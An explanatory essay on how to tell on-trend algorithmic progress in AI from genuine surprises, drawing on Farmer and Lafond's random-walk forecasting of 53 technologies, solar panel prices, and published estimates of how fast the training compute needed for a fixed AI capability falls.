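# How to tell on-trend algorithmic progress from genuine surprises in AI

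## Algorithmic progress, cost curves and what counts as a surprise

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given performance. Training a model on a large body of data takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If new methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the FLOP, that is threefold algorithmic progress. Researchers have measured gains of this kind in data going back to 2012. A new model that does much more for much less money may therefore be a breakthrough or may continue the existing trend, and it can be hard to tell which on the day of its release.

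### Where cheaper AI comes from

Developers have improved AI by spending more on computation, buying better hardware and finding better algorithms. Spending more moves a developer along a curve of performance against cost. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gives made-up but typical numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better hardware and better algorithms shift the curve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) from algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP). In Amodei's example, a twofold gain in either cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million.

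A common measure, "effective compute", combines spending and algorithms in one number. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a lab uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is what 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been with last year's methods.

Nobody observes the efficiency gain directly. Researchers usually estimate it as whatever improvement the growth in training compute fails to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over once economists have counted labor and capital. The estimate therefore includes gains from other sources. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of it, so "algorithmic" is probably a misnomer. The measured gain also depends on scale.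 In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The term "algorithmic progress" also covers more than one quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates, all of which have costs halving every six to eight months, but notes that two measure the efficiency of training a model and the third measures the efficiency of running it.

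### Following the cost of a fixed capability

Total spending is a poor guide to algorithmic progress because, as Amodei explains, developers put each gain in efficiency back into training a smarter model. The cost of the best model therefore keeps rising while the cost of any particular level of ability falls. To see the fall, an analyst has to choose a fixed capability level, such as a set score on a benchmark (a standard test for models), and record over time the least anyone has had to spend to reach it. The resulting series is called a performance curve. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of tests.

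Suppose the first model to pass some test costs $100 to train, another passes it a year later for $33, and a third passes it a year after that for $11. The cost falls by a factor of about three each year, but on an ordinary chart progress seems to be slowing, because the cost drops by $67 in the first year and only $22 in the second. Taking logarithms turns equal factors into equal steps. The natural logs of the three costs are 4.61, 3.50 and 2.40, a straight line that falls by about 1.10 a year.

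That yearly step is the drift, μ, which is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. It is negative when cost falls. Here μ is −1.10, and e to the power −1.10 is about 0.33, which matches the threefold yearly fall in cost.

Real costs fall less evenly. If the middle cost is $25 instead of $33, the log falls by 1.39 in one year and by 0.82 in the next. The average is still 1.10, because the drift depends only on the first and last points. Volatility, written K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost around the drift. Here K is 0.40, which means that the cost should land within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast in about two years out of three. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a forecasting model from only the drift and K, in which log cost moves each year by the drift plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

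### Three readings of one point

A forecaster who extends the earlier smooth series of $100, $33 and $11 expects the next model to cost about $3.65, but it costs $2.

Whether that is surprising depends on K, the volatility, and the smooth series has too few yearly changes to estimate it reliably. It has only two, and they are almost identical, so the measured volatility is close to zero and any departure from the trend would look extremely unlikely. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder form of this problem, with many series only 15 or 20 points long, and pooled 53 technologies to test their method. Here the forecaster can take a K of 0.40 from longer records of similar technologies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the cost should fall 19 times out of 20, then runs from about $1.67 to $8, which includes $2. Allowing for error in the drift as well would widen it slightly.

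With a borrowed K of 0.20 the interval shrinks to roughly $2.46 to $5.40, and the same $2 is well outside. At this stage three readings are open:

- The point lies within the expected range. The drift and the volatility are what they were, and this was a good year.
- The point is a jump, a one-off departure from the trend, after which the old rate may resume.
- The point marks a rate change, a lasting change in the slope of the trend.

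All three account for $2 perfectly well. They part company only in what comes next:

| Reading | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Yearly falls from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected range | $11 | $2 | $1.00 | $0.22 | 5.5×, 2×, 4.5× |
| Jump | $11 | $2 | $0.66 | $0.22 | 5.5×, 3×, 3× |
| Rate change | $11 | $2 | $0.36 | $0.07 | 5.5×, 5.5×, 5.5× |

The top two rows end at the same price but differ in how much the other years vary. In the top row, the five yearly changes since the start have a standard deviation of 0.40, so a 5.5-fold fall is not unusual for this technology. In the jump row, the price falls almost exactly threefold in every year but one, so the exception stands out.

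Confirming a rate change takes years. Each year adds about 0.6 to the gap in log cost between the jump path and the rate-change path, while the cumulative effect of random shocks grows only with the square root of the number of years. With K at 0.40, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations after one further year and reaches 3 after four. One cheap model therefore isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed.

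Estimating a rate of progress from too few models can be very misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of its own method would report that figure. A more likely explanation is that the two developers were not equally efficient to begin with, in which case the drop reflects Grok 4's lower efficiency more than progress made in a month.

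### Catch-up and frontier progress

The toy series tracks catch-up progress, which is the fall in the cost of reaching an ability after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is improvement in the best capability available, and the relevant part here is how much algorithmic improvements add for a given growth in compute. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws this distinction and explains why only catch-up progress is easy to measure. Measuring it takes a release date, a benchmark score and an estimate of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an older method would have done with a compute budget it never had. Researchers do this by training a family of small models with the old method and extrapolating upward, so any error in the extrapolation carries over to the estimate.

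Catch-up and frontier progress can run at different speeds. Once a strong model exists, others can catch up faster by training a small model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for 3% of the training compute. On a catch-up chart, that is a more than thirtyfold fall in compute. But distillation depends on an existing strong model, and does not by itself let anyone train a model better than the best one. Conversely, Scher notes that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms may matter more there than a catch-up curve would suggest. A shock on a catch-up curve is therefore weak evidence about the frontier, and reports of "surprising" models often don't make clear which kind of progress is involved.

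### The question as a test

One can test a claim that a model is a surprise by asking what a forecaster would have predicted from the earlier data alone, how wide the spread of that forecast would have been, and how far outside the spread the new point fell.

In January 2025, people argued over whether DeepSeek's low training cost was a surprise. The Chinese company had released a model called V3 that came close to leading American models on some tasks, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Weeks later it released R1, which added a reasoning stage, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, replied that V3 was on trend. He estimated that costs usually fell about fourfold a year, so matching American models from a year earlier should cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than those models,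 by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so an on-trend V3 would cost about eight times less. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few" tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the actual ratio about three to eight.

This is the right kind of argument, and far better than comparing V3 with the billions that American companies spend in total. But Amodei gives a prediction and a distance with no spread, so a reader cannot tell whether a twelvefold gap would have been a surprise or normal variation. The drift is also a guess. The 2020 estimate he cites, which leaves out hardware, was 1.68-fold a year. With that figure, the expected gap shrinks from eight to about 3.4, near the bottom of the real range, and whether V3 looks on trend or ahead of it depends on what "a few" means. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the answer and argued for export controls on chips in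 the same essay. Farmer and Lafond warn generally that when uncertainty is large, a point forecast can be dangerous if people take it too seriously, and that applies here.

### Why planners and regulators need the answer

Several laws and proposals use training compute to identify risky models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. As training budgets grow, ordinary models cross such thresholds, and algorithmic progress lets capable models stay below them.

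That second problem has now arisen in practice. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released during the year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic once endorsed 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the 10²⁵ threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two men disagree about both policy and how much compute it takes to be at the frontier.

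Labs have begun to discuss other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. OpenAI had published its own trend the month before and proposed that labs adopt limits based on it.

The rate of algorithmic progress determines how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today can be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years; at sixtyfold, in less than seven months. A one-time tenfold jump would have the same effect immediately, but a regulator could lower the threshold once and return to the old schedule. If the rate rose from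 threefold to ninefold a year, each tenfold cut in the threshold would last about one year instead of two.

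## A forecasting model tested on 53 technologies

Records of AI costs go back little more than a decade, so there are few chances to check how far forecasts based on them usually miss. Other technologies have longer histories. Farmer and Lafond start with three ways of making electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. A watt of solar panel capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. To test whether such patterns continue, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the prices known at past dates, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting.

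### Passing noise or lasting shocks

In its general form, Moore's law is the idea that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. With y for the natural logarithm of cost, that gives a straight line with slope μ, the drift. Real costs stray from the line, and a forecaster has to decide what a stray cost will do next. Most earlier work used a line with passing noise:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

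The deviation e(t) affects only its own year. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here each year starts from wherever the previous year ended, so the shock n(t) stays in the cost permanently.

The two forecasting models can predict quite different prices from the same data. Suppose the series of $100, $33 and $11 from the previous section is followed by an AI model that costs $2 when the trend implied $3.65. If prices follow a fixed trend with temporary noise, the next AI model should return to the old trend and cost about $1.22. If prices follow a random walk, developers keep the gain, and the next AI model should cost about $0.66.

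The models also differ in how uncertainty grows. In the trend-line model, a forecaster who knew the line exactly would have error bars no wider for 20 years ahead than for next year, which is hard to believe of any technology. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the error bars widen over time. Most price records are too short for a standard statistical test to tell the two models apart directly, so Farmer and Lafond compare their forecasts instead. The random walk forecast better on average, especially over short horizons.

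### How the forecast error grows

The random walk is simple enough that one can work out the size of the error by hand. Suppose a forecaster has the last m yearly changes in log cost. The estimated drift, μ̂, is their average. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds the estimated drift τ times:

forecast = y(t) + μ̂τ

What actually happens is that the true drift μ applies τ times and τ new shocks arrive:

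outcome = y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

Subtracting one from the other leaves an error with two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The sum in brackets comes from the shocks. Each has variance K², where K is the volatility, and they are independent, so together they have variance τK². The other part comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks cause the mistake in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

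variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the terms in the brackets for a short window of 5 yearly changes, and the total for a long window of 33.

| Years ahead (τ) | Shocks (τ) | Misjudged drift, m = 5 | Total, m = 5 | Total, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 32.1 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast of next year's cost comes from the random yearly shock. Error in the estimated drift contributes as much as the shocks when the horizon is as long as the window of past data, and more beyond that. With five years of history and a K of 0.15, a 20-year forecast has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 in log cost, a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. The forecast is a median, so the cost is equally likely to land above or below it.

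All this assumes that the forecaster knows K. In practice K must be estimated from the same few changes as the drift, and a short record can make it look too small by chance. Farmer and Lafond divide the error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. The result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. With m = 5, a 95% interval has to reach 2.78 estimated standard deviations to each side instead of the usual 1.96, and the average squared normalized error is twice what it would be if K were known.

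The toy AI series has only two yearly changes, so the multiplier is 12.7 and the interval is too wide to be useful. Using a K from other technologies avoids this, but the drift is still estimated from only two changes. Adding a term for the uncertainty in the drift widens the earlier interval for a K of 0.40 to between about $1.40 and $9.50. With a K of 0.20, the $2 model still falls just outside the interval.

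The Student t distribution is the same for every technology and forecast horizon. After the rescaling, the errors of a three-year forecast for polystyrene and a 15-year forecast for transistors should look like draws from the same distribution, which justifies pooling the 53 records.

### Shocks that carry over

Yearly changes in cost tend to resemble the changes just before them, so the full model lets part of each shock carry over into the next year:

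y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v(t) is the new shock, with variance σ², and θ is the share of the shock that repeats a year later. If θ is 0.63, a shock that lowers log cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year, and the correlation between one year's change and the next is about 0.45. If θ is zero, the model is the plain random walk.

Some of this correlation arises because many of the price records are yearly averages. Averaging a pure random walk over each year is enough to produce a θ of about 0.27.

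The forecast stays the same, but its error bars widen. The variance of the error becomes σ² times

A* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²](τ + τ²/m)

and K² is now (1 + θ²)σ². The horizon still enters through τ + τ²/m, so the error grows in much the same way from a higher level. For the same K, with m = 5 and θ = 0.63, the variance at long horizons is about 1.7 times that of the plain model. Farmer and Lafond also tried using θ to improve the forecast itself, and the gain was only a few percent even one year ahead.

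### The data

Most of the data came from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. It collects published cost and price records for many technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. Many chemical series, for instance, stop around 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year.

After removing near-duplicates and adding a few records of their own, Farmer and Lafond had 66 series, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer durables, food and DNA sequencing. They then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. The log cost of nuclear electricity had risen by 0.13 a year.

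The 53 remaining technologies improve at very different speeds and contribute very unequally to the test. The length of each technology's record determines its value in the last column.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift (μ) | Volatility (K) | Hindcasts up to 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 28 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 105 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 450 |
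| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 430 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 370 |
| Milk, US | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1,270 |

### What the hindcasts found

For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive yearly prices, which give five changes, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the window forward one year and repeated the process. They chose such a short window because it allowed many forecasts, 6,391 in all.

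The number of forecasts makes the test look bigger than it is, because the forecasts overlap and one bad year spoils dozens of them at once. To allow for this, the researchers simulated artificial price histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, made the same forecasts from them, and repeated this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how far the real errors could depart from the theory by chance.

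The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula predicts. But the plain random walk, with θ at zero, predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. With θ at 0.63, the predictions fit at every horizon, though they were slightly low one and two years ahead. The pooled errors also followed the Student t distribution. Deviations as large as the observed ones appeared in 16% to 21% of the data sets simulated with θ at 0.63, depending on how the deviations are measured, and in about 1% or less of those simulated with θ at 0.25.

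Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors, so that match doesn't count as a test of the model. The test is whether the model predicts how the errors grow over 20 horizons and the shape of their distribution, and it could easily have failed on both. When they estimated θ from each price record separately and set aside eight unreliable results, the average was only 0.27. They point out that such short records give poor estimates of θ. But something other than carry-over may also be making the errors larger, such as drift that changes occasionally, which a single fitted θ would hide.

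Forecast errors shrank steadily as the window of past data grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, about as much as a constant rate of progress would imply. If rates of progress changed often, old data would mislead and a short window would give the best forecasts. Only 20 of the 53 technologies had records long enough for the 16-year window, but for those, prices from more than a decade earlier still helped. There was also little sign of heavy-tailed shocks, meaning extreme years that come more often than a bell curve predicts.

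At long horizons, the forecasts also tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias is small enough to be chance. Beyond that there is real evidence of it, though from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies.

A fifth of all the forecasts are for US milk. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight, and when they discarded a random half of the technologies, which they tried 10,000 times. But only five of the 53 series have log costs that fall by more than 0.12 a year: DNA sequencing, transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Together these account for about 1,040 of the forecasts, or 16%, so the model has been tested much less on technologies whose costs fall quickly than on those whose costs fall slowly.

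### Fast technologies are volatile

The faster a technology improves, the less steady its progress. A straight line through the 53 series gives

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

and explains 87% of the variation in K. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year should have a volatility of about 0.06, and one whose log cost falls by 0.50 should have about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this. They suggest that fast-improving technologies may be riskier investments, with risk and return going together, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

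Suppose the log of a technology's cost normally falls by 0.50 a year, a drop in cost of about 39%, and one year it falls by 1.00, or about 63%. A fall at least that large should still happen about one year in ten, because the extra 0.50 is only 1.25 times the expected volatility.

The relation is less reliable than the 87% figure implies, because its steep end depends on those same five series. A curve fitted to the logarithms of both quantities does nearly as well, with an R² of 0.73, but differs from the straight line at high speeds. For DNA sequencing, the line gives a K of 0.66 and the curve gives 0.45, but the actual value is 0.83. For transistors, the line gives 0.40 and the actual value is 0.24. By most estimates, AI costs fall faster than any of these, so applying the relation to AI means extrapolating beyond the data.

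### A forecast for solar panels

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 to 2030. They fitted the model to all 33 yearly changes since 1980, which gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, and set θ to 0.63.

The central forecast lowers the log price by 0.10 a year for 17 years, a total of 1.70, which takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars. For the spread, τ + τ²/m is 17 + 8.8, or 25.8, and the carry-over of shocks raises this to 47.4. Multiplying the square root of 47.4, about 6.9, by K gives a standard deviation of 1.03 in the log price. The 95% prediction interval for 2030 runs from about $0.02 to $1.13 a watt.

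The price would be no lower than in 2013 only if it were at least 1.70 above the forecast in logs, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 5%, which matches the paper's figure. Without the carry-over, it would be about 1.3%.

The same arithmetic can compare two technologies. One example is a hypothetical rival to solar that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no cost trend. The median cost forecasts cross after about 11 years, in 2024, and the model also gives the probability that solar is cheaper at any given date.

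Much of the solar forecast can now be compared with actual prices, though no single series exactly continues the forecast's price data, which came from market research firms. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), a widely used long-run record, switches to benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe from 2010. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, an International Renewable Energy Agency report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), gives recent European prices. Chinese export prices are lower, according to two pv magazine articles published a year and a half apart, *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments* (2025) and *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). TOPCon is a high-efficiency cell design.

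The forecasts below allow for US inflation of a little over a third since 2013.

| Panel | Price per watt | Central forecast | Standard deviations below forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, sold in Europe, 2025 | $0.27 | $0.34 | 0.3 | Dardour and colleagues |
| High-efficiency, sold in Europe, 2025 | $0.15 | $0.34 | 1.0 | Dardour and colleagues |
| TOPCon, exported from China, February 2025 | $0.084 | $0.34 | 1.7 | pv magazine |
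| TOPCon, exported from China, July 2026 | $0.109 | $0.31 | 1.2 | pv magazine |

Every price is below the central forecast but inside the 95% interval, which for 2025 runs from about $0.07 to $1.67. That interval is so wide that prices are unlikely to fall outside it. Without the carry-over term, it would run from about $0.10 to $1.10, and the Chinese price of February 2025 would fall outside. The central forecast for 2030 is about $0.20 in 2025 dollars, and high-efficiency panels in Europe were already cheaper than that in 2025. For the 5% outcome to happen now, prices would have to rise between fourfold and tenfold by 2030.

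Some of the fall may not last. Chinese factories had far more capacity than they could use, and Dardour and colleagues report that companies there often sold panels close to or below cost. A random walk treats such discounts as permanent progress. By January 2026, prices had risen more than 30% in about a month, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026), as buyers absorbed higher cell prices and the end of Chinese export rebates. In July 2026 the export price was still about 30% above its February 2025 level, when the usual decline would have lowered it by about 13%. On these numbers, at least part of the noise in panel prices is temporary.

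Solar is also a flattering example, because people have long expected it to do well. For a broader check, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Statistical models came closer than experts, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The long-range hindcasts had the opposite bias and overestimated progress, so no simple correction would fix both.

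Researchers still use this family of models. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used a method validated on more than 50 technologies to estimate that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (November 2026) relied on Moore's law for its main forecast of solar costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production instead of time, usually misses in the same direction as Moore's law and by a similar amount.

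### Where the model is weakest

The most serious weakness for anyone applying the model to a young technology is how the 53 technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at their complete histories, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done. Someone who predicted then that nuclear power would improve would have been wrong, but the hindcasts leave out that error. The database is also selective, since people are more likely to keep price records for products that succeed. Both effects probably make the error bars too narrow for a technology whose future is still in doubt.

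Farmer and Lafond think other flaws in the data, by contrast, made their forecasts less accurate. For example, the data don't distinguish older television sets from later, much better ones, so the price understates the progress. AI researchers avoid this problem when they track the cost of a fixed level of capability. Farmer and Lafond did not correct every series because it was too much work.

They also doubt that a single θ suits every technology, since drift and volatility vary so much. Because each record covers so few years, though, they judged that one shared value would forecast better than 53 separate, poor estimates. An interval that is right on average across many technologies can still be too wide for a steady one and too narrow for an erratic one.

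The model also doesn't treat breaks in the trend separately. Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear breaks, but that these are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. The errors from these breaks are still included in the totals, which makes the error bars more realistic. But it also makes the next break harder to spot, because every past break makes the technology look more volatile.

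DNA sequencing shows how much difference this can make. Its 13 yearly costs, from 2001 to 2013, have a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. The cost of sequencing a human-size genome fell by roughly a third a year until October 2007, when it was about $7.1 million. A year later, as laboratories switched to a new generation of machines, it was about $340,000, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which supplied the data.

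Measured against the drift and volatility of the whole series, that twentyfold drop is 2.7 standard deviations from the trend, which is rare but not outlandish. But a forecaster in 2007 would have had only the five yearly changes up to that point, which have a volatility of about 0.2. By that standard the drop was nearly 12 standard deviations from the forecast, and even with the fat tails of the Student t distribution, the odds against it were thousands to one. The drop itself inflates the volatility of the whole series, which is 0.83 with that year and about 0.47 without it. To find out whether a drop in cost was a surprise at the time, one has to estimate K from the years before it.

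## Training compute needed to reach a fixed capability

Unlike the prices of transistors and solar panels, the compute needed to train an AI model to a given standard has no existing record, so researchers build one. They choose a performance level, find the models that reach it, estimate the compute used to train each one, and keep only the models that needed less than any before them. The rate at which the required compute falls is the estimate of algorithmic progress. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year, and much of the difference comes from how researchers build the record.

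### The AlexNet series

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the fixed capability. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Hernandez and Brown counted the training FLOP that each of 15 later classifiers needed to match that score, multiplying the FLOP per picture by the number of pictures in one pass through the training data and by the number of passes.

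Measuring training compute in FLOP instead of dollars excludes savings from cheaper chips and from using them better, which can be large. In one contest to match the accuracy of a later classifier, ResNet-50, entrants cut the training cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years.

Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Only five of the 15 later classifiers set a new record for the least compute needed.

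| Year | Record-setting model | Compute needed (AlexNet = 100) | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 100 | – |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 23 | 4.3× |
| 2017 | MobileNet v1 | 9.0 | 2.6× |
| 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 4.8 | 1.9× |
| 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 4.1 | 1.2× |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 2.3 | 1.8× |

The measured gain depends on how the models are trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how quickly a model adjusts during training often raised the measured efficiency of the later models by a factor of two to four.

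### Why records fall in steps

GoogLeNet held the record for least training compute from 2014 until 2017. The yearly changes in the natural log of the record from 2013 to 2019 were 0, −1.47, 0, 0, −1.56, −0.18 and −0.59. The drift is −0.54 and the volatility is 0.70, well above the 0.43 that Farmer and Lafond's line gives for a technology improving at that speed. At the end of 2016, a forecaster might have concluded from two flat years that progress had stopped, but the record fell by a factor of 4.8 in 2017.

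Yet researchers were improving image classifiers throughout those flat years. ResNet, released in 2015, was much more accurate than GoogLeNet, but it needed more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy, so it set no record. ShuffleNet, which set records in 2017 and 2018, uses the shortcut connections that ResNet had made popular, so an advance from 2015 first appeared in the series two years later. The record for least compute also can't rise, whereas the random walk allows shocks in both directions.

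The record for the least compute needed to reach a capability can fall without any algorithmic progress if developers release more models, because the most efficient of a larger group is likely to be more efficient. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that, even after adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, a spread that wide means the best of 100 models will typically be about four times as efficient as the best of ten. Some of the spread must come from errors in the compute figures and from models that specialize in the benchmark, but these can also produce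 records.

The same data give very different rates for the average and the record. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. They also tracked the smallest model to score at least 15% after a correction for guessing. Over about two years, its compute fell 50-fold among ten major developers, or roughly sevenfold a year. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or roughly 90-fold a year.

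### Fitting every model at once

The alternative to following records is to fit one equation to all the models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text, using the average prediction error, or loss. Earlier researchers had found that loss falls in a regular way as the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), N, and the amount of training data, D, grow. Ho and colleagues added a yearly improvement to each:

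L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the time in years, and a and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + d. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, so a + d is about 0.99 and effective compute grows about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

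This is the origin of the familiar "threefold a year" figure. It is probably also the source of the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a 2024 study for its figure. The report's estimate ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason at length.

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly distort the result, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

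### Estimates for recent models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, works with ability on many tests instead of text prediction. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score rises with the log of training compute, F:

C = k·log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since Meta trained each generation with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

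The weakest part of the estimate is k, the slope of capability against compute. LLaMA 2 alone gives a slope of 0.20 and a rate of fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. When the slope is lower, it takes more compute to match a given improvement in methods, so the same improvement looks bigger. Allowing for the uncertainty in both k and b, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

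As a check, the researchers built record series directly. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands and fitted a line to the records in each band that had at least three. On the capability scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 at its release in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09.

| Yearly fall in compute | Capability bands with that rate | Models in each band |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.0–2.3 and 2.1–2.4 | 8 and 6 |
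| 3× | 0.9–1.2 | 11 |
| 5× | 0.8–1.1 | 12 |
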